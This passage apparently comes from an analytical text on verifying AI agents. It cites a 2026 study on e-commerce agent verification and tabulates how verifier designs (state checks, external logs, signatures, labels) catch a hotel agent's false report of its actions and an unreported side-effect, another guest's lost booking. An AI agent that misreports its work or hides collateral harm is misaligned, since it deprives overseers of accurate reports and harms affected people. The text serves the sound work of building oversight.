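How much evidence a verifier needs depends on what it has to decide. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) examines this for simulated shopping. A program can tell from the final cart whether the agent bought the right items. The verifier needs the log of the agent's tool calls to check whether the agent took an action it claims it took. To decide whether an early search failed, the verifier also needs to know when the customer first asked for the item, so the simulator fixes the timing of these requests before the conversation begins.

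The next table applies each design to the hotel agent's two errors. The false report is in the agent-written channel, and the other guest's lost booking is in the unseen channel.

| Design | The false report | The other guest's lost booking |
|---|---|---|
| State overrides the agent's account | Catches it | Catches it only if the verifier also compares bookings that the task did not mention |
| New checks on the finished environment | Catch it | Catch it only if a check covers other bookings |
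| Claims traced to their source | Catch it | Catch it only if a requirement covers other bookings |
| Log outside the agent's reach | Catches it if someone compares the report with the log | Catches it if the command passed through the collector and someone examines it |
| Signature on the agent's report | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Unverified" label | Warns the reader but does not refute the report | Misses it |
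| Lower weight on the report | Reduces the reward for it | Misses it |

The first three designs address the agent-written channel. They help with the unseen channel only where a record exists and someone has thought to check it. External logging addresses the unseen channel directly because it adds evidence. Signing the agent's own words addresses neither channel.

Withholding the agent's reasoning, labelling where a score came from and requiring several summaries to agree all deal with evidence the verifier already receives, so a verifier that used these methods would also miss the lost booking.
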